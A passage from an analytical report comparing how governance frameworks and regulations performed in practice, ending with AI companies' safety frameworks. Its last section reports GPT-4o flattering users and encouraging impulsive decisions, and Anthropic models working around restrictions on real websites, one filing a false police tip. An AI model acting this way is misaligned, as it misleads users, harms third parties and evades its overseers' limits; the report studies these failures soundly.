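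Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for employers that post nothing, because outsiders can't tell whether they are breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a tool that the law covers, may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, in order to comply. The law affected that company's behaviour, but its website would look the same as that of a company ignoring the law.

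The audits that employers did post had suspiciously good results. They reported impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

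Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. Local Law 144 doesn't ban tools with low impact ratios, but publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case. An employer that doesn't publish faces a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if someone notices the violation. The published audits can't show whether hiring tools have become fairer, because the employers with the worst results may be the least likely to post them.

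### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

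The 32 companies were some of the easiest to check because all of them had published audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had taken the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review did not include companies that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One test caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak evidence of compliance because most complaints may never arrive and applicants often don't know that an algorithm has scored them.

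The agency agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These include better complaint tracking and more help from the city's technology office. It would not investigate why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the agency no power to look for violations on its own, but the state auditors concluded that it did.

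Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more money and staff, a research division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. More investigators would help with the poor reviews and lost complaints, but employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

A small trial could have exposed several of these faults before July 2023. Twenty test calls would almost certainly have revealed that the hotline was misdirecting callers, since it misdirected three in four. Asking 50 employers how they used their hiring software and whether they thought the law applied would have shown how many could exempt themselves. Public comments on the rules could in theory have raised the exemption problem, but commenters could not have found the hotline fault by reading the rules.

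### Failures of uptake and operation

When a procedure fails, the remedy depends on whether people used it. Rewriting a procedure that people don't use may achieve nothing, and more training won't help if they use it and it doesn't work.

| Procedure | Result | Level of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's bias test and reweighting | Staff carried them out, but the correction did not last | Operation |
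| Amsterdam's pilot review | Found the bias, and the city stopped | None |
| New York employers' duty to post audits | 18 of 391 posted one | Possibly uptake, since nobody knows how many had to |
| New York's formal workbook for investigations | Staff did not use it in their reviews | Uptake |
| New York's complaint hotline | Misdirected 75 per cent of test calls | Operation |

New York's framework is difficult to judge because its workbook went unused. The department's staff missed problems that the state auditors found, but they had not followed the city's own procedure for finding them, so the workbook might be excellent or useless. A city that copied it because it looked thorough, or rejected it because of the audit, would be relying on a desk validation.

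The Amsterdam pilot provides much better evidence about its procedures because people followed them. Close management has that advantage, but the pilot doesn't show how well people would follow the same procedures in a busy, unsupervised office.

### What sandboxes count

Regulatory sandboxes also try products on real users, usually with firms that volunteer. The British Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox is the most studied, but much of the evidence is about how the firms fared. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering. They were also 50 per cent more likely to raise any capital, and more likely to survive and to file patents. Firms entered in stages, which helped the researchers separate the effect of entry from general changes in funding.

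These are reasonable measures of success because one of the main purposes of a sandbox is to help start-ups raise money, as an earlier version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), explains. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found evidence of benefits beyond participating firms. By then, sandboxes operated in 57 countries.

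Sandbox firms' better funding doesn't show that their customers were safer. A lending app could survive by charging borrowers high late fees, and investors might favor it because a regulator had admitted it to the sandbox. To measure the effect on customers, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and refunds per 1,000 customers at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside. If they counted only complaints, they would also have to allow for sandbox customers being told how to complain.

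The European Union's AI sandboxes are too new to show how often governance frameworks hold up in deployment. Even if all 12 systems in Spain's sandbox worked without a serious failure and were a random sample of high-risk systems, the share of all high-risk systems that fail seriously could still be as high as 22 per cent. The sample was not random, because companies have little reason to show a regulator systems they can't defend.

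Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot assessed the testing firms as much as the products. It began in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that were already using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, wanted the tests to cover whole applications, not just the underlying models. An application connects a model to an organisation's data and other software, so it can fail in more places than the model alone.

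The initiative by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation tested real systems that were in use, which removes one weakness of desk validation. The results came out on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. That makes the method harder to copy, because another organisation could follow the same steps with less skilled people and miss faults the experts caught.

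AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists the pilot's aims as informing future testing standards, building a market for outside testing and guiding the development of testing tools. The pilot can achieve all three without showing that tested applications cause less harm. Showing this would require following the 17 applications for a year or two and comparing the faults users encountered with those the testers had reported. A successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), has been running since July 2025 and could do this with its own participants.

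### Volunteers, supervision and time

A pilot that relies on volunteers can produce better or worse results than general use would. Organisations that offer their applications for outside testing may already be more careful than most, which would make the results look better. A sandbox may instead attract firms whose unusual products don't fit the existing rules and could be riskier than average. Smart Check's pilot had less of this problem, because the applicants didn't choose to take part. But the city of Amsterdam did, and a city that shares its code with journalists is probably not typical.

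Close supervision mostly makes a pilot's results look better. A firm in the British sandbox will probably answer complaints promptly if its case manager asks about them every week. It might take a month once it has 50,000 customers and nobody is asking. Pilots in other fields also often lose some of their effect when organisers scale them up. A regulator could check for this by requiring firms to report the same figures for a year after they leave the sandbox.

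Short pilots also miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot seriously misleads one customer in 1,000 each year. A six-month pilot with 200 customers has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Amsterdam found its problem in a few months because the model was flagging too many people from the start. If the model had instead made one disastrous mistake per 5,000 applications, the pilot would probably have ended without anyone seeing one.

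## Counts of how often predictions and approvals held

Amsterdam's pilot and New York's hiring law are single cases. In a few other fields, researchers have gathered many predictions or approvals made on paper and checked how each turned out, so they can calculate how often they held. None of these studies is about AI governance frameworks.

### Forecasts of what regulations would do

Before a US agency issues a major regulation, it estimates the costs and benefits, which requires guessing how many firms the rule will affect, how they will respond and how much harm their response will prevent. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews these estimates, compared them with later evidence for 47 regulations issued between 1975 and 1996. The regulations included pesticide bans, car safety rules and limits on workers' exposure to lead. OMB (2005) called an estimate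 accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it.

| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | No later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 (38%) | 19 (40%) | 2 (4%) | 8 (17%) |
| Costs | 12 (26%) | 16 (34%) | 12 (26%) | 7 (15%) |
| Benefits relative to costs | 11 (23%) | 22 (47%) | 14 (30%) | 0 |

If the forecast in the last row was too high, the regulation was worse value than the agency had predicted. For 15 rules, later evidence covered only the costs or only the benefits, and OMB assumed that the other forecast was accurate. Excluding those rules hardly changes the result, as 8 of the remaining 32 forecasts were accurate (25 per cent).

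The benefits row overstates how accurate the agencies' forecasts were. Twelve of the 18 accurate forecasts were for pesticide bans, and OMB mostly measured benefits as physical quantities, so the forecast for a ban was accurate by definition if the ban stayed in force. Excluding the 13 pesticide rules leaves 26 benefit forecasts with later evidence, of which six were accurate (23 per cent) and 18 were too high (69 per cent). Later analysis of three workplace safety rules, on logging, scaffolding and electricity generation, found no benefit.

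Forecasts of benefits relative to costs were too high for 11 of the 13 rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, and never too low. But for the 34 rules from other agencies, forecasts were too low slightly more often than too high (14 against 11). Only nine of those 34 forecasts (26 per cent) were within the 25 per cent margin.

OMB used the 47 rules for which it could find a later published estimate. They aren't a random sample, and they make up less than a tenth of the major rules of the period. Researchers may have been more likely to study rules that had gone surprisingly well or badly. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, a 2006 review, calls another well-known estimate of regulatory costs "deeply problematic" and OMB's comparison "slightly less so".

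An inaccurate forecast can still support the right decision. The car safety agency overestimated how many lives airbags would save by a factor of three or more, but airbags were still a relatively good investment after researchers corrected the figure. Likewise, an AI governance framework that prevents half as much harm as its designers expected might be worth keeping.

### When a rule costs less than expected

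Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 (50 per cent) and too low for three (11 per cent). The lower costs were sometimes good news. Power stations that had to cut sulphur pollution, for example, found that they could burn a mixture with 40 per cent low-sulphur coal, when the forecast had allowed for only 5 per cent.

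But a rule also costs less when firms don't follow it. Steel companies spent far less than expected on protecting coke oven workers, mainly because they had not fully complied. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in an earlier working paper with the same main title that society also gets less from the rule in such cases.

The working paper therefore also compares each rule's actual reduction in pollution or exposure with the agency's prediction. Of 25 predictions, ten (40 per cent) were accurate, nine (36 per cent) were too high, four (16 per cent) were too low, and two could not be judged. Predictions failed at different levels, with the coke oven rule failing at uptake and a programme of vehicle inspections failing at operation, because repairs cut emissions far less than expected while costing only slightly more.

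Harrington and colleagues looked for cases by searching the literature and asking more than 50 experts. Several experts were sure that good evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers couldn't find it. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of regulation. Permits have a market price, which makes their cost easier to measure, and the economists who do most of these studies like permits.

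The OMB and Harrington counts also have 15 rules in common, and their conclusions about those rules sometimes differ. After the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the pesticide dinoseb, it gave peanut farmers an emergency exemption to use a cheaper pesticide. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the agency had overestimated the cost of the ban, while OMB concluded that it had underestimated the cost, since farmers would not otherwise have needed an exemption. So two teams of economists could reach opposite conclusions about the same rule even with a numerical definition of accuracy.

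*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), a more recent review on a question closer to governance, covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA regulations. For nearly 70 per cent of the regulations, or about nine of the 13, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. This sample isn't random either, as it leans towards power stations, which have to report unusually detailed data. But the review avoids two weaknesses of OMB's count, in which only five of the 18 EPA rules were economically significant and 13 relied on a single unpublished study.

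An unexpected response can be an improvement, as the coal mixture was. It is still a problem for desk validation, because a worked scenario usually tests the response its author expected. The electricity retailer's exercise assumed that staff would log complaints about the chatbot. They might instead tell callers to ignore the chatbot, which could protect some customers but would leave the duty manager with an empty log.

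### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Covid-19 then tested every country in the index at about the same time.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study of deaths up to July 2020, tested the expectation that countries with higher scores would have fewer deaths per million people. It found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (0.31, where 1 is a perfect correlation). According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most of the published tests found that the Global Health Security index had failed.

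The result depended partly on when it was measured, because a study that ended in the first summer of the pandemic mostly showed which countries the virus had reached first. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the larger European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's designers would have hoped.

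It also changed because researchers corrected the death figures. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90 per cent of its deaths and the other 30 per cent. The official figures will be 900 and 300, and the country with the better health system will appear to have done three times as badly. Age also makes countries with high scores look worse, since they tend to have older populations and Covid-19 was much more dangerous for old people.

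*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, adjusting for income, and shows the effect of each correction. A ratio below 1 means that countries scoring 10 per cent higher on the index had fewer deaths.

| Deaths counted | Ratio of death rates | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
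| Corrected for missing reports | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Also corrected for age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The corrected result is more believable than the simple comparison, because a country's pandemic planning shouldn't be faulted for an older population or for honest record-keeping. But the protective effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The corrections also depend on estimates of unreported deaths, and researchers made them after the simple comparison was known to be unfavorable to the index.

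A score that predicts reasonably well on average can also be a poor guide to a single country. Goldschmidt's correlation of −0.55 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in death rates unexplained. Britain, for example, scored highly but had planned for the wrong pandemic.

The reporting problem applies to AI, since a retailer that logs complaints well will record more chatbot errors than one that logs none.

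### Recalls of approved AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, so researchers can count every device rather than only those somebody chose to study. Nearly all of them were authorised through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to test it on patients first.

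Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty (6.3 per cent) had been recalled at least once. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device recently.

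The share of approvals that held is probably below 94 per cent, because many devices had been on sale for only a year or two, and Lee and colleagues estimate that about 8 per cent are recalled within five years. A device that hospitals hardly use may also have a serious fault that nobody has noticed. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more devices, so more people can find the faults.

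Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* with 903 devices, 43 of which the makers had recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have a recall, but most of that difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference. They report a higher risk where information about a study was missing, but they counted an 80 per cent probability as sufficient evidence, which is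 a looser standard than usual.

The type of device probably explains part of the original gap. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone. A scanner can overheat or lose its connection whether or not anyone has tested its algorithm on patients. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for device type, so their figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of validation. Careful companies may also be more likely both to run a study and to build a reliable product.

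In the 2025 study, "clinical validation" included both prospective trials and running the software on old patient records, which is closer to a desk test than to a trial. Among recalled devices, those tested on old records averaged 1.9 recalls each, those tested in prospective trials averaged 2.0, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. The comparison leaves out devices that were never recalled, so it can't show whether trials are worth the extra effort.

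A recall also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and a device that is never recalled may not have helped anyone. The title of a 2026 article, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, summarizes the evidence on outcomes.

### When field results shrink

A successful trial with real people is much better evidence than a desk test, but its results may not hold in general use. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied "nudges", small changes such as rewording a letter so that more people reply. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government teams, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points.

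The government figure includes every trial the two teams ran, whether or not it worked. Journals tend to publish the trials that found a large effect, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to this selection. Most of the gap therefore arose because the published trials overstated the typical effect, not because civil servants carried out good ideas badly.

The surgical safety checklist is closer to a governance framework because it is a written procedure that a team has to follow. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation before the surgeon starts. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries.

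Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with the odds of death falling by up to about a fifth, but not with anything close to the halving at the original eight hospitals.

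Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, replied in an editorial that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because staff weren't really using it. A team can tick every box without stopping to talk, and three months is not long to change how surgeons and nurses work together. His explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the problem in Ontario was poor uptake rather than the checklist itself. The original study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have contributed to its result.

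But if supporters blame every disappointing result on poor implementation, no result could count against the checklist. To test their explanation, someone would have to watch operations, record how teams used the checklist, and see whether patients did better where teams used it properly. A health minister deciding whether to make checklists compulsory also needs to know what happens in ordinary hospitals with ordinary levels of enthusiasm, which is what the Ontario study measured.

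### How close the counts come to AI governance

The percentages below shouldn't be averaged, because they cover different kinds of failure, such as a forecast that missed by 30 per cent and a scanner that its maker recalled. An average would depend mostly on how many published studies covered each kind.

| Evidence | What counted as holding up | Result | Resemblance to an AI governance framework |
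|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, 47 regulations | Forecast of benefits relative to costs within 25 per cent | 11 of 47 (23%) | Moderate: written rules that organisations must carry out, but a strict numerical test |
| Harrington and colleagues, 25 rules | Predicted cut in pollution or exposure accurate | 10 of 25 (40%) | Moderate, for the same reasons |
| Fraas and colleagues, 13 regulations | Firms complied roughly as predicted | About 4 of 13 (31%) | Fairly close: it concerns how organisations respond to a rule |
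| Lee and colleagues, 950 AI devices | No recall by November 2024 | 890 of 950 (94%) | Weak: AI, but approval of a product rather than of a procedure |
| Ren and colleagues, 723 AI devices with known study status | No recall by August 2024 | 492 of 505 with a study (97%); 201 of 218 without (92%) | Weak, for the same reasons |
| Global Health Security Index | Higher scores went with fewer deaths | No count; about 10% fewer deaths per 10 per cent on the index, after corrections | Moderate: a score for capacity on paper, but for whole countries |
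| Nudges | Effect as large in government trials as in journals | No count; 1.4 points against 8.7 | Weak: small changes to letters and forms |
| Surgical checklist | Deaths fell after general adoption as they had in the first study | No count; no clear fall in Ontario | Close in kind, but only one procedure |

Of the evidence here, the EPA regulations and the surgical checklist most resemble a governance framework, since both depend on people in organisations changing their behaviour to follow a document. In both cases, the hardest thing to predict was what people would do with the document. The high figures for medical devices come from a much easier test, which a device passes if nobody has reported a problem serious enough for a recall.

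## AI companies' safety frameworks in use

AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks for dangers that their models did not yet pose, so they could test the frameworks only on hypothetical scenarios. Some of those scenarios have since occurred. Anthropic has the longest public record. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

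These frameworks consist of if-then commitments. A company describes a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, and tests whether new models have reached it. If one has, the company must strengthen its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, as well as protection against theft of the model.

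The electricity retailer's suspension rule has the same form, but its trigger is five complaints, which anyone can count. Deciding whether a model would "significantly help" an attacker takes judgement, and nobody can run the most direct test, an actual attack.

### What was hypothetical in 2023

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, according to its announcement of the third version (Anthropic, 2026). Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. The first version described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic didn't know what safeguards models several generations away would need.

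The plan also relied on guesses about how other companies and governments would react. Anthropic hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade them that the danger was real. It expected that one company might be unable to provide some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, and hoped that governments would be helping by then.

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established that any model needed them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of practical laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

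Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution and reports that they were feasible at reasonable cost. This counts in favour of the framework, because a written rule pushed the company to build classifiers it might otherwise have postponed. But the tests meant to determine whether the safeguards were required were inconclusive, and a company in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that they were not.

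### Which commitments changed

Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions. These are some of the main ones:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before models reached it |
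| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for automated research; limited fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

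Some of these changes look like ordinary fixes. The three-month interval, for example, had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Others are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 must protect against in the same month that it activated the standard. It argued that the main danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

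The weapons threshold raises the same doubt. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" capable attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help such attackers but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that its models met the threshold.

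Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the largest change. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Now it promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or when it lags behind competitors who have all shown that they can contain catastrophic risks.

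Anthropic gave three reasons for giving up the commitment: its tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone else, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The commitment was written for a hypothetical scenario, and Anthropic gave it up partly because of a different one, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

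The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the policy always allowed revisions and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought it was more binding.

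In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Karnofsky is right about the text. But anyone who used the 2023 version to predict what Anthropic would do at the higher levels would have been wrong, and allowing such predictions was much of the point of writing it down. Anthropic replaced the commitments before its models reached those levels, so the original rules failed because they were never applied there, and nobody will learn how well they would have worked. Nobody knows how well Britain's pandemic strategy would have worked either, because ministers set it aside when Covid-19 arrived.

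### The threshold for automated research

Another threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, because this could bring on all the other dangers before anyone is ready. It is met if models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

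In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Probably no one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was low but calls it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in November that Anthropic had already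 crossed it. She works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so better tests may not settle such disputes soon.

Readers outside the company can't resolve the disagreement either. AP (2026) reported that a broader METR investigation found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's summary.

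On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration or when. Acting on a forecast is reasonable because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

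Not all the planned safeguards were ready. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had expected AI to reach this point in early 2027 at the soonest. One of the main safeguards, with a target date of 1 January 2027, is a complete record of important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models. The record is one of five example goals that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Anthropic reports completing three of the others and has retired the fourth, which was to make its models follow their published principles.

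One of the completed goals was to build an automated system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards. In 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best attack submitted by outside hackers. This is good evidence of operation if the comparisons were fair, but Anthropic set the goal, did the work and assessed the result.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls the steps that the company has taken "voluntary and unilateral". A pause that he chose is better evidence about his judgement than about the written rules of the 2023 policy. Pausing releases also doesn't by itself slow the company's internal research, which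 the threshold covers.

### Failures in deployment

Anthropic's August report also revealed that the ASL-3 classifiers had never covered everyone. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that the classifiers blocked none of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors' background checks were too weak to stop even a basic attacker.

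A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no alerts. In its February risk report, Anthropic had rated the danger "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. It has since corrected the rating to "low". Like the Nimrod's safety case, the report described a protection that was missing from part of the real system.

Anthropic then had one of its models search all the contractors' messages for dangerous biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 transcripts and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming, and found no clear misuse.

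This evidence is reassuring but incomplete. Anthropic admits that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker as a red-teamer, whose transcripts would have looked like part of the job. Even with no clear misuse in thirty transcripts, up to about one in ten of the red-teaming transcripts could still have been misuse. Anthropic also thinks that finding this gap makes other unknown gaps more likely.

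OpenAI had a different kind of failure on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its release checks but made the model more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

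The trial involved real users, so lack of realism doesn't explain the mistake. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates earlier and give feedback, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the metrics look good. The last change matters most, because the testers had noticed the problem but couldn't stop the release.

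Anthropic reported a third kind of failure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

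Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent the same thing from happening in a test. It may also make the tests less like real use, which is a drawback because models already often treat their situation as a possible test.

Capability thresholds would not have prevented the false tip, because filling in a web form requires no dangerous capability. Outsiders can sometimes find problems before they cause an incident. In 2026, for example, an outside review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the company then addressed.

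| Case | Uptake | Operation | Outcome | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 classifiers | Partial: not applied to contractors | Nobody noticed the gap for eleven months | No clear misuse found | Anthropic |
| Research threshold | Anthropic declared it met, with some safeguards unfinished | Tests could not settle whether models had crossed it | Too early to judge | Anthropic, and METR with redactions |
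| Sycophantic update | Staff ran the release checks | The checks approved a bad model; the withdrawal worked | Users received bad advice; no count of harm | OpenAI, though users saw the behaviour themselves |
| Actions on websites | Restrictions existed | Models got around them, and detection took two months in the police case | Minimal, in Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic, and the police on the false tip |

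None of these cases provides a failure rate. Anthropic appears often because it publishes a lot about its own mistakes, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have made fewer.

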